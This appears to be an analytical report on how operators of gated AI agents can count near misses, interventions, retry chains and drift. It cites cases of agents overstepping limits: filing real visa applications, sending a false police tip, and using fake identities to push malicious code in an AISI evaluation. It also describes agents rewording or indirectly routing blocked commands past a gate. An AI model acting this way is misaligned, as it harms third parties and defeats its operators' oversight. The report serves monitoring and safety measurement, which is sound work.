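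In October 2026, three US agencies (the national standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on highly capable AI agents, which the US government calls "super intelligence" agents. The guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. The actions count whether or not they affect an outside party. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

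*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's tests in which the near miss is a near breach of control, a step before near harm. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Hoefer considers this close to a control incident because the model left the practice environment. By a definition based on harm, it looks more like a near miss.

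The word "uninstructed" also excludes many actions that are relevant to a gate. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action as instructed if the operator or an adversary directed it, for example through a prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the agent reads). They do not regard such an action as the primary cause of a control incident. But a harm estimator should give a dangerous command a high score whoever suggested it. An operator who wants to judge the estimator should therefore count these cases and record where each action came from.

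The table applies four of these approaches to the same events.

| Approach | Harmful action blocked by the gate | Allowed, then stopped by a later safeguard | Allowed and completed, no loss by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Near miss | Near miss | No-harm incident |
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard |
| US control practices | Near miss, if a breach was foreseeable or imminent | Incident, if it significantly broke the operator's limits without instruction | Incident, on the same condition |
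| Gated AI system, as defined below | Confirmed block | Near miss | Near miss |

### An operational definition

For a system with a gate, an action is a near miss if it meets four conditions:

1. The gate let the action through.
2. A reviewer judges that it would have caused harm if nothing else had intervened.
3. Someone checked the outcome and found no loss.
4. The reviewer can name the safeguard or the piece of luck that prevented the loss.

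The third condition excludes unchecked actions from the count. The fourth requires the reviewer to explain how the action would have led to harm. Suppose an agent deletes a directory without looking inside, and the directory turns out to be empty. This is a near miss because luck prevented the loss. If the agent had first listed the contents and found none, the deletion would have been harmless. The delete command is identical in both logs, so the reviewer needs to see the steps before it.

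The definition applies to one named gate at a time. If a second gate stops an action that the first one allowed, the action is a near miss for the first gate and a block for the second. Adding up near misses across gates would therefore count some actions more than once.

### Blocks and narrow passes

If a reviewer confirms that a blocked action was harmful, the estimator got that case right, so the block is not a near miss. Reporting such blocks as near misses would make a gate look worse the more harmful actions it stops. Confirmed blocks are still worth counting, because their number shows how much danger is reaching the system and they belong in the denominator of the near-miss share.

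A narrow pass is an allowed action whose harm estimate was just under the threshold. A computer can detect narrow passes, as it can detect two aircraft passing within a set distance, without anyone judging whether they were dangerous. Most are harmless. In the example week, only 40 of the 10,000 highest-scoring allowed actions were harmful, so counting them all as near misses would include about 250 false ones for every real one.

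Narrow passes are useful because the operator can count them the same day, without labels. A growing number of scores just below the threshold can mean that the estimates have slipped downwards, or that users or agents have found wording that scores slightly lower. It can also mean that ordinary work now includes more borderline tasks, so the operator needs to label a sample before drawing a conclusion. Counting narrow passes does not help detect unfamiliar harms that receive ordinary low scores.

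Only a wrongly allowed action is direct evidence of an error. But a single case does not prove that the estimator is badly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated estimator will give low estimates to some actions that turn out to be harmful. To test calibration, the operator can add up the estimated probabilities of harm for all allowed actions, which gives the expected number of harmful actions among them, and compare the total with audit results. If the total is 50 but auditors estimate that 200 harmful actions were allowed, the estimates are too low.

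### Coding severity

A near miss causes no damage, so its severity code has to describe what could have happened. In As'ad's framework, reviewers rate the worst reasonable outcome if nobody had intercepted the event as minor, moderate, major or catastrophic. They consider only reasonable outcomes because they could imagine a catastrophic one for almost any shell command.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations set severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance. They mention factors such as the action taken and the impact on internal or external systems, but list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, operators need to write their own, with examples. For a coding agent, "minor" might be lost work that someone can restore within minutes, "moderate" a day of lost work, "major" a leak of customer data, and "catastrophic" permanent damage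 to many organisations or danger to life. Two reviewers should score the same cases independently at first, because disagreements show where the descriptions are too vague.

As'ad adds the severity scores into a single Near Miss Index. If the levels count as 1 to 4, a week with forty minor near misses and a week with ten catastrophic ones both have an index of 40. Few operators would consider those weeks equally worrying, so reporting the number at each level is safer. Confirmed blocks need severity codes too, because without them the operator can't tell whether the gate has become worse at stopping the most serious actions while its overall performance looks stable.

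### Coding what stopped the harm

As'ad's framework records whether a person, an alarm, the patient or chance revealed the event. For an AI system, it helps to record separately what prevented the loss and how the operator found out, because the two can differ. If an AI system deletes a customer's database, the customer's backup might prevent the loss, while the operator learns of the deletion only from an audit two months later.

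The first field could have the values "later automated control", "operator's staff", "outsider", "the agent itself" and "chance". If chance accounts for a growing share of near misses, the later safeguards are catching a smaller share and the operator should expect more harm, even if the total number of near misses has not changed.

Each entry also needs separate dates for the action and its discovery. Hoefer describes another case from Anthropic's tests, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The operator should count a near miss in the week of the gate's decision, even if it is discovered later. Because of these late discoveries, the latest week's count will usually be too low, and the operator should compare it with the counts earlier weeks had when they were equally recent.

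### Duplicates from one cause

Suppose a faulty script leads an agent to propose the same dangerous deletion 100 times in the example week, and the gate allows every one, but a permission setting prevents any loss. Near misses rise from 45 to 145, and the near-miss share from 4.5% to 13.2%, although the operator has found only one new weakness in the estimator.

Several near misses can have the same cause, so we can give each one a cause identifier and report both the number of actions and the number of causes. Confirmed blocks need to be grouped the same way. If the operator merges repeated near misses but counts each retry of a blocked command separately, the share of near misses comes out too low.

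A count that merges near misses with the same cause should also keep the total number of events. A blind spot that an agent hits 100 times a week is more dangerous than one it hits once, because each attempt is another chance for the later safeguard to fail. The number of causes is better for statistical tests, which usually assume that events are independent. Repeated events from one cause make a weekly count vary more than independent events would.

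### What the near-miss share isolates

The near-miss share is the number of near misses divided by the sum of near misses and blocked actions confirmed as harmful. If r is the gate's recall and q is the fraction of wrongly allowed actions that cause no loss, then

near-miss share = q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + r].

The number of harmful proposals cancels out, so a busier week does not change the share. The table compares the original example week with three others. In the last column, recall stays at 95%, but the later safeguards prevent only half of the losses instead of nine tenths.

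| | Original week | Recall falls to 80% | Harmful requests double | Later safeguards weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 800 | 1,900 | 950 |
| Near misses | 45 | 180 | 90 | 25 |
| Harms | 5 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Near-miss share | 4.5% | 18.4% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Miss rate (1 − recall) | 5% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

In a week when harmful requests double, a plain count of near misses also doubles, even though the gate works as well as before. Dividing the count by all proposed actions doesn't correct for this, because total traffic barely changes. The near-miss share stays at 4.5% in that week but rises to 18.4% when recall falls, so it distinguishes the two cases.

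The near-miss share is misleading in the last column, where it drops even though harm rises from 5 to 25, because actions that used to be near misses have become harms. An operator watching only the share might think things had improved. Counting harms along with near misses in both the numerator and the denominator fixes this. In the last column, this gives (25 + 25) / (25 + 25 + 950) = 5%, which is the miss rate and depends only on the gate.

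As'ad's framework also includes the ratio of reported near misses to reported harms. In the example, this ratio stays at 9 to 1 across the first three columns even though recall falls, then drops to 1 to 1 in the last column. It is therefore a good measure of the safeguards behind the estimator, but a poor measure of the estimator itself.

Even the miss rate depends on both the estimator and the threshold. If an operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the miss rate can rise with no change in the estimates. A fair comparison of two periods applies the same threshold to the logged estimates from both, as far as the labels allow. A new kind of harmful request can also raise the miss rate without any change to the estimator's software. Running the current estimator on a stored set of old labelled actions helps to distinguish a change in traffic from a change in the estimator, because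 the miss rate on that set stays the same if only the traffic has changed.

#### Which labels it needs

The operator needs to audit allowed actions to find near misses and harms, and blocked actions to find confirmed blocks. If the operator skips the second audit and counts all blocks in the denominator, the rate for the original week is 45 / 10,045, or 0.45%. If a new tool then triggers 10,000 additional harmless blocks, the rate falls to 0.22%, which makes the gate appear twice as good.

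A change in how many near misses the operator finds can be just as misleading. Suppose it finds 9 of the 45 and has a good estimate of the 950 confirmed blocks, which gives a share of 0.9%. If better monitoring then finds 18 of the 45, the share doubles to 1.9% with no change in the gate. As'ad similarly notes that hospital managers often cannot tell whether a rise in reports means worse safety or more willing reporters, and that fear and workload suppress reports of near misses more than reports of harm. Audit samples with known selection probabilities avoid most of this problem. Near misses that arrive through complaints or staff reports are still worth investigating, but they belong in a separate series.

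Near misses also give little advance warning unless the operator finds most of them. The small operator, with a hundredth of the traffic, expects 2.25 near misses in five weeks with a healthy gate and 9 after recall falls to 80%. If it finds them all and treats six or more as a warning, a healthy gate triggers the warning in under 3% of five-week periods and the degraded gate in 88%. Waiting for two harms caught the degraded gate in only about a quarter of periods, with a similar rate of false alarms. If the operator finds just one near miss in five, it expects to find 0.45 with a healthy gate and 1.8 with the degraded one. A warning at three or more then catches the degraded gate in only 27% of periods, which is little better than counting harms.

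These figures describe how quickly near misses reveal a fall in recall. Finding out whether near misses also predict later harm requires evidence from real accidents.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a real case that shows the definition's uses and limits. In July 2026, the institute ran a cybersecurity evaluation of seven models on two simulated networks, with 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

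The most serious attempt targeted an open-source project. Using fake identities, an agent pressed one of the project's maintainers to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. On the evidence AISI published, this attempt meets the second, third and fourth conditions for a near miss, because the code would have been dangerous, AISI looked for real-world harm and found none, and an outsider stopped the attempt. The potential severity was at least major, since the project was in public use.

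The case does not meet the first condition. AISI had given the agents open internet access and deliberately switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so no gate of that kind misclassified these actions. With no blocks to count, the near-miss share would be 100% regardless of how well the filters work. The case is therefore evidence about the agents and the later safeguards, but not about a harm estimator.

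The human safeguards held, but according to AISI the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. For example, a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI also found that some actions had a limited real-world effect, so a reviewer would need to classify the outcome of each of the 19 separately.

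On 28 July, a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The activity had begun three days earlier. The team found all 19 only after reviewing every run with automated scans and expert analysis. An operator who counted only alerts would have recorded far fewer.

#### Why 10 in 122 is not a deployment rate

The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%), but this rate depends heavily on which models the institute included. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

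The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. A standard margin of error around 8.2% would therefore be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the cases were independent.

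The conditions were also far from ordinary use. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. Eurasia Review warns against reading the numbers as a failure rate for commercially available AI. To estimate that rate, we would need to know how often deployed agents meet similar tasks with similar access, and how often working filters would stop them. We would also need to calculate the rate per deployed session or action instead of per test run.

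An operator could still use the 19 actions as test cases by reconstructing them in a sandbox and counting how many its own gate blocks. This would show whether the gate detects this behaviour, but the actions have so few underlying causes that blocking 17 of the 19 would not establish a recall of about 89%.

### What the law requires developers to report

Published incident figures also depend on the legal threshold for reporting, which can be high. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents went well beyond a near miss, yet California officials said it did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union, so the same event could appear in one regulator's records and be missing from another's.

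California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm". In the enacted text, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. That category excludes break-ins that injure nobody and nearly all near misses.

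The choice of threshold was political. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, describes SB 53 as the narrower law that the governor signed after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident. He has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can test it because the bill never took effect.

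OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Because of the word "could", the proposal would cover some events before any damage occurs. GovAI goes further and recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use.

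Near-miss reports remain voluntary under the federal practices. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should first meet their legal duties and may then share near misses with NIST and the NSA. The practices also call for keeping rejected actions and tool calls where an investigation needs them. Hoefer points out that developers have a reason to hold back, because a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when.

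A low number of published reports is weak evidence that few near misses occurred. If a state broadens its reporting criteria, reports will rise when the change takes effect, even if the systems behave as before. An operator can avoid a similar jump in its own figures by keeping its internal definition fixed and broader than any legal one. If it also records injuries, access to third-party systems and whether anyone instructed the action, it can select the cases each regulator requires without changing how it counts.

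## Reading repeated abstentions and substitutions

The gate logs every intervention automatically, but a near miss is recorded only after a reviewer finds it. Interventions are also far more common, with 10,000 in the example week compared with 45 near misses. An operator can therefore chart interventions from the first day. Interpreting a change in the chart is harder, because an intervention can be a harm avoided, a false alarm, or a repeated attempt at something the gate has already refused.

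### Choosing the unit

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 interventions each occurred alone in an episode, and the other 4,000 came from 200 episodes in which the gate intervened 20 times on the same request. Then only 6,200 episodes had an intervention, and 3% of those accounted for 40% of the interventions.

For the table, we also assume that the week has 100,000 episodes and 20,000 users, 4,000 of whom encountered at least one intervention. We assume that a replacement action ran after half of the single interventions, and that in the long episodes the gate blocked every replacement until the agent stopped.

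| Measure | Calculation | Example week |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per proposed action | Interventions ÷ proposed actions | 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1% |
| Episodes affected | Episodes with an intervention ÷ all episodes | 6,200 ÷ 100,000 = 6.2% |
| Users affected | Users with an intervention ÷ all users | 4,000 ÷ 20,000 = 20% |
| Repeats | Interventions after the first on the same request | 200 × 19 = 3,800 |
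| Mean chain length | Interventions ÷ requests with an intervention | 10,000 ÷ 6,200 = 1.6 |
| Replacements blocked in turn | Blocked replacements ÷ all proposed replacements | 3,800 ÷ 6,800 = 56% |
| Harmful replacements | Harmful replacements that ran ÷ replacements that ran | 15 ÷ 3,000 = 0.5% |

These measures can change by different amounts. If the 200 long episodes become 300 the next week, interventions rise by 20% but affected episodes by only 1.6%. If the operator instead stops every episode after three blocks, the original 200 long episodes produce 600 interventions rather than 4,000, and the total falls by a third although the estimator is the same. Counting by user can also reveal a single cause. If 150 of the long episodes come from one customer's faulty script, that script accounts for 3,000 interventions.

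Operators need to define "proposed action" because the intervention rate depends on how actions are counted. The technology blog gu-log (2026) explains that Claude Code's auto mode treats several shell commands joined by "&&" as one action. If a new version of the agent joined its commands in pairs, the same work would yield half as many proposed actions. The number of blocks would hardly change, so the intervention rate would roughly double. In a two-stage gate, the operator also has to count final verdicts rather than first-stage flags. Auto mode's first stage alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, about twenty times as many as the full classifier blocked.

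### Why the overall rate misleads

The fall in recall to 80% lowers the intervention rate only from 1.000% to 0.985%. When harmful requests double and the gate works as well as before, the rate rises to about 1.09%. An alarm triggered by a rising rate would therefore miss the fall in recall and go off when the estimator is fine.

The long chains make this worse by adding noise. If episodes of each kind occur independently, the variance of the weekly total is the sum of the squared episode sizes, 6,000 × 1² + 200 × 20² = 86,000, and the standard deviation is about 293. For 10,000 unconnected interventions it would be 100. An alarm set at 10,600 interventions would go off in about 2% of normal weeks and about 88% of weeks with twice the usual number of harmful requests. After recall has fallen to 80%, it would go off in only about 0.5% of weeks, less often than when the gate was healthy. A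 second alarm for low counts, set at 9,400, would catch the degraded gate in about 6% of weeks.

Harmless blocks make up most of the total, so they can easily hide a change in recall. If they change by a tenth, the total moves by 905, six times as much as when recall drops by 15 percentage points. A doubling of harmful requests is still worth knowing about, since actual harm doubles with it. But the operator needs another measure, such as the near-miss share, to tell whether the estimator has changed.

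Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a system behaves reliably when it notices a gap in its own reasoning and then abstains or passes the case to a person. On that view, a rise in abstentions can be an improvement.

### What can move the count

| Cause | Why interventions might rise | Why they might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | More harmful requests, or more harmless ones that look dangerous | Simpler tasks, or harmful requests of a kind the estimator does not recognise |
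| Threshold | The operator tightened it | The operator loosened it |
| Estimator | A new version gives higher scores | A new version gives lower scores |
| Adaptation | Agents retry more often, or users probe the gate | Users or agents have learned what passes, or have learned to avoid dangerous actions |

Three checks separate these causes. The first is to apply the old threshold to the new logged scores, and the second is to run the current estimator on stored actions. Both also help to interpret the miss rate. The third is to look only at first attempts by new users, who have had no chance to learn from earlier blocks.

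| Cause | Does the old threshold undo the change? | Do scores on stored actions differ? | Do new users' first attempts show the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | No | No | Yes |
| Threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptation | No | No | No, or only weakly |

Any two causes differ in at least one column. For a gate like auto mode, whose threshold lies in the wording of its instructions, the operator does the first two checks together by running the old and new versions on the same actions.

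The third check fails if people share a trick in public, because new users then know it from the start. A growing cluster of scores just below the threshold would still point to adaptation. An update to the agent's own model also changes the traffic, so the operator should look at the version fields before blaming the users.

If the evidence suggests that the traffic has changed, the operator still needs audits of blocked and allowed actions to learn whether the new traffic is more dangerous.

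### Retry chains

A retry chain begins when the gate blocks an action and the agent still has the goal that led to it. The agent reads the reason for the block, changes the action and tries again. If the gate evaluates each attempt separately and nothing limits the number of attempts, this can go on indefinitely. Pan and colleagues class unbounded retrying as a failure of the operating loop, which can occur even when each output looks plausible. If the gate correctly blocks twenty attempts in a row, the fault is in how the agent handles refusal, not in the estimator.

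Each attempt is still another chance for the estimator to make a mistake. Suppose an agent keeps rewording one harmful command, and the gate blocks each version independently with a probability equal to its recall, r. The chance that at least one of k versions passes is 1 − rᵏ. At 95% recall, this is 14% for three attempts and 64% for twenty. At 80% recall, it is 49% for three attempts.

At recall r, the gate blocks an average of r / (1 − r) versions before one gets through, which is 19 at 95% recall and 4 at 80%. A gate with lower recall therefore produces shorter chains. An operator who saw the number of repeats fall might conclude that the agent had become more cooperative, when the gate was actually letting a version through sooner.

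Real attempts are not independent. An agent that repeats an identical command will usually get the same verdict, so it gains less than the formula suggests, but one that changes exactly the feature the estimator relies on can gain more. So the comparison between good and bad gates is more reliable than the percentages.

To interpret a chain, the operator has to know how it ended. The agent may have found a harmless alternative, given up, asked the user, or reached a limit on attempts. It may also have got a reworded version of the refused action past the gate, which is the most important ending for judging the estimator. A program can find candidates by comparing the last blocked action with the next allowed one. If both affect the same file, account or recipient, a reviewer should look at the pair. The comparison also has to cover indirect routes, such as writing a command to a file and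 then running the file. According to gu-log, auto mode's classifier evaluates what such a file contains.

Chains can also reduce the work of reviewing. The 200 long episodes contain 4,000 blocks, but reviewers need to label only one block in each episode to learn whether the original request was harmful. If most of the requests were harmless, the chains are a sign that the gate keeps stopping legitimate work, and affected users may look for ways to switch it off.

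### Whether the substitute is any safer

A system can choose a substitute by letting the agent plan again, switching to a fixed default such as saving the work and asking the user, or passing the request to another model with fewer permissions. According to Anthropic, when auto mode blocks an action, Claude "usually finds a safer way to proceed on its own" or asks. An operator needs to know how often Claude finds an alternative that looks safer, and how often that alternative is actually safer.

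Each method has its own weakness. An agent that replans still has the original goal and may look for another route to the same harmful result. A fixed default does not adapt to the situation. Another model may lack the context that made the request dangerous, for instance if it receives only the latest message.

The system should therefore estimate the substitute's harm as well. Suppose the threshold is 10%, the proposed action has a 12% probability of harm, and the default action that replaces it has a 15% probability in this situation. If the system runs the default without checking it against the threshold, the log will record a successful intervention even though the risk has gone up. A sounder rule lets the substitute run only if it passes the threshold and carries less estimated harm than both the proposed action and doing nothing.

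Searching for the safest substitute introduces a bias. If a system generates ten candidates and takes the one with the lowest harm score, it tends to select candidates whose harm the estimator has underestimated. This effect grows with the number of candidates. The chosen substitutes' scores will then be too low on average even if the estimator is well calibrated on ordinary actions, so the operator should check calibration for substitutes separately.

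In the example week, the gate blocked 56% of the proposed replacements, but almost all of the blocked ones came from the long episodes. Agents proposed replacements in 3,200 episodes, and the gate blocked at least one in only 200 of them (6%), so the 56% doesn't mean that agents could rarely find an acceptable alternative.

Under the table's assumptions, 15 of the 3,000 replacements that ran were harmful. These 15 are among the 50 harmful actions the gate wrongly allowed, which leaves 35 among the other 987,000 allowed actions. A replacement would then be about 140 times as likely to be harmful as any other allowed action. The figures are invented, but it is plausible that harm is more common among replacements, because a replacement usually follows an attempt at something that looked dangerous. If replacements were harmful at the assumed rate, reviewers would find one harmful action for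 every 200 they label, so replacements deserve their own group in the audit sample.

Many services also switch to a fallback model when the main one is overloaded or too expensive. Harm estimates don't trigger these switches, so counting them as substitutions would make an outage look like a surge in dangerous requests.

### Predicting harm from the path within an episode

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts violations from the order of events, which a count of interventions leaves out. In its example, an agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and then emails a summary that still contains personal details. A gate that checks one step at a time may allow all three, even though together they leak data.

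Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For instance, once an agent has read sensitive data, an irreversible network action puts it at "violated". From recorded episodes, the researchers estimated a matrix P whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one level to another in a single step. The probability of going from level i to a violation within h steps is then

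(Pʰ) in row i and the column for "violated".

The monitor looks up this number for the current level and type of task, and intervenes if it is too high.

The paper also concludes that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left alone for long enough. This follows from the model's design, in which data exposure and tool level can only go up and each level has some chance of leading to a higher one. Real agents finish their tasks and stop, which is why the monitor looks only a few steps ahead.

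Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, several times each, and set aside 72 of the resulting 357 episodes for testing. The monitor flagged 36 of the 38 test episodes with a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe ones (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe episodes.

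Task type alone may explain most of this success. Violations occurred in all 100 episodes of research and communication, in 80 of 100 episodes of data handling, and in only 6 of 157 episodes of system administration and debugging. A rule that ignored the agent's path and flagged every episode of the first two types would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe episodes (11.7%). The researchers built the test set to preserve the mix of task types and outcomes. If they preserved it exactly, the rule would have caught 36 of the 38 violations in the test set and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe episodes, the same as the monitor.

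Such a match is unsurprising given the fitted probabilities. The chance of a violation within five steps was between 56% and 67% from every level in data handling, and below 5% from every level in the two technical categories. Any threshold between 5% and 56% therefore produces the same result at every point of an episode in these categories. The path may still help with timing, but the test does not show that it improves detection.

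The test is also small. The 95% confidence intervals run from 83% to 99% for detection and from 5% to 27% for false positives. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the episodes as independent, although many were repeated runs of the same task. More than half of the test episodes contained a violation. If only 1% of a real system's episodes did, about one alarm in 13 would be correct at the same error rates.

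The labels are also a problem because the rules behind them are based on which tools the agent used, not on what it sent. An email could still count as a violation even if the agent had removed all personal data from it. The study does support the claim that, on these tasks, a monitor with information about the type of task did much better than one that assessed steps in isolation. A stronger test would keep whole tasks out of the training data and report results within data handling, the only category where both outcomes were common.

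In the paper, pooling all the tasks made an agent at "mild" seem more likely to commit a violation within five steps (46.3%) than an agent at "critical" (29.5%). Mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, where violations were universal. Within each task category, the higher levels were more dangerous. Pooling intervention counts can reverse an ordering in the same way, so an operator should compare counts from similar tasks.

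### When people override the system

People also intervene, by rejecting a proposed command, correcting an output or taking control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge such oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of overrides does not measure. They also distinguish taking over when a system reaches its limits from detecting a system's error. The log should record these separately, because the system may have requested help in the first case but would have continued in the second.

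A low override rate can mean that the system rarely errs or that nobody is paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures cited by the technology blog Hyrax, but this number alone fits both explanations. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands helps to decide between them. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

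In an ordinary log, that decline would look as if the agent were becoming safer. With planted commands, the operator can tell whether it was, because they know how many dangerous actions there were. Operators should therefore keep override rates from long and short sessions separate, and test with planted commands before treating a falling rate as good news.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but people also reject plans because they want a different design, so only some of these rejections concern harm.

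### What vehicle disengagements taught regulators

Companies testing automated vehicles have counted test drivers' interventions for more than a decade, and California has required annual reports since 2014. Its former rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases where the vehicle left autonomous mode because it detected a failure and cases where safety required the driver to take control immediately. Companies had to report where and why each disengagement happened, who initiated it, and how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month.

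The mileage supplies the exposure that raw counts lack. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Its monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. After Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03 to allow for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from zero. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were still distinguishable from zero. In the example week, the long retry chains make the variance 8.6 times as large as it would be for independent events, so the same correction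 would nearly triple the standard error.

Small differences between companies can be noise too. Lampinen, in the trade magazine *Automotive World*, quotes one year's disengagement rates as 0.076 per 1,000 miles for Waymo, over 1.45 million miles, and 0.082 for Cruise, over 831,040 miles. That is about 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise. Even if all of them were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the rates would be about 0.024, four times the difference.

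The rates would not have been comparable even with more miles. Traffic Technology Today points out that the same system may disengage more often in a dense city than on a quiet motorway. Drivers also differed in when they judged that safety required a takeover. A company that told its drivers to step in early would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait, though its testing might be safer. Pan and colleagues add that the count misses hazardous driving in which nobody took over.

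*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), states that the agency did not intend the reports for such comparisons. It also notes that companies did not have to report disengagements from vehicles operating under deployment permits. The record therefore covered testing but not commercial service.

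California dropped the measure in 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says it "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. The statement describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, but the rule's own wording, about failures and safety, is narrower, so companies could also have read the definition in either way.

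The California DMV's new rules require companies testing with a driver to report each month every takeover that followed a system failure relevant to driving, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. The equivalent for a gate is to count every block, even when a replay suggests that the action would have been harmless. Companies also report their mileage monthly. For commercial deployments, the draft rules called for quarterly failure reports, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

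Companies testing driverless vehicles must report immobilisations, in which a vehicle stops and somebody has to move it. These are abstentions with consequences of their own. Companies must state how long the vehicle stood still, whether it blocked emergency services or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of their vehicles were stuck together. An operator of a gated AI system could record similar details about each abstention, such as how long the task was stuck, what depended on it and who had to resolve it.

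The rules also require reports of hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the vehicle decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. Like a narrow pass, hard braking is easy to count but isn't necessarily an error. Braking hard for a child is correct, so the company must also report what the system perceived, with "no recognized object" as one of the options. That entry separates probable false alarms from braking for a visible reason.

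The new failure measure has its own gap, because the DMV defines a relevant failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a driver takes over because a working system has misjudged a situation, a company might not count that as a failure. A harm estimator's worst errors are of this kind, since software that is running normally can still give a dangerous action a low score.

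## Detecting drift that makes harm estimates worse

An operator can look for drift by comparing current inputs and harm scores with those from launch. This comparison can use every logged action and needs no reviewers. But one kind of harmful drift can leave the logged inputs and scores unchanged.

### Three kinds of drift

| Drift | What changes | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | A new customer brings more database work |
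| Label shift | How often harm occurs | Attackers send twice as many harmful requests of the usual kind |
| Concept drift | Which inputs are harmful | After an update, a storage tool's "delete" command erases files instead of moving them to a recycle bin |

Covariate shift can lower recall even if every command is as dangerous as before. Suppose the gate blocks 98% of harmful file commands but only 80% of harmful database commands, and one harmful command in six involves a database. Overall recall is 95%. If database commands grow to half of all harmful commands, recall drops to 89%. If the gate blocked the same share of both types, this shift would not change recall.

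Label shift doesn't change recall, because harmful actions look the same as before, but it makes the estimates miscalibrated. When harmful requests double, the odds that a given action is harmful roughly double too. An action with an estimate of 6% now has a true probability of about 11%, but a gate with a 10% threshold still lets it through. The operator can correct this by doubling the odds in every estimate.

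Real drift often mixes these kinds. In a medical example from Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, a flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. They argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, whatever its kind. In another of their examples, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the classifier still separates the two classes well because they are so far apart.

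### Why concept drift can be invisible

Suppose that in the example week, 150 of the allowed actions are deletions that used to be recoverable. After the storage tool's update, each destroys a file someone needs. The gate now allows 200 harmful actions instead of 50, as many as when recall fell to 80%. But the agent issues the same commands, the estimator gives them the same scores, and the gate still intervenes 10,000 times.

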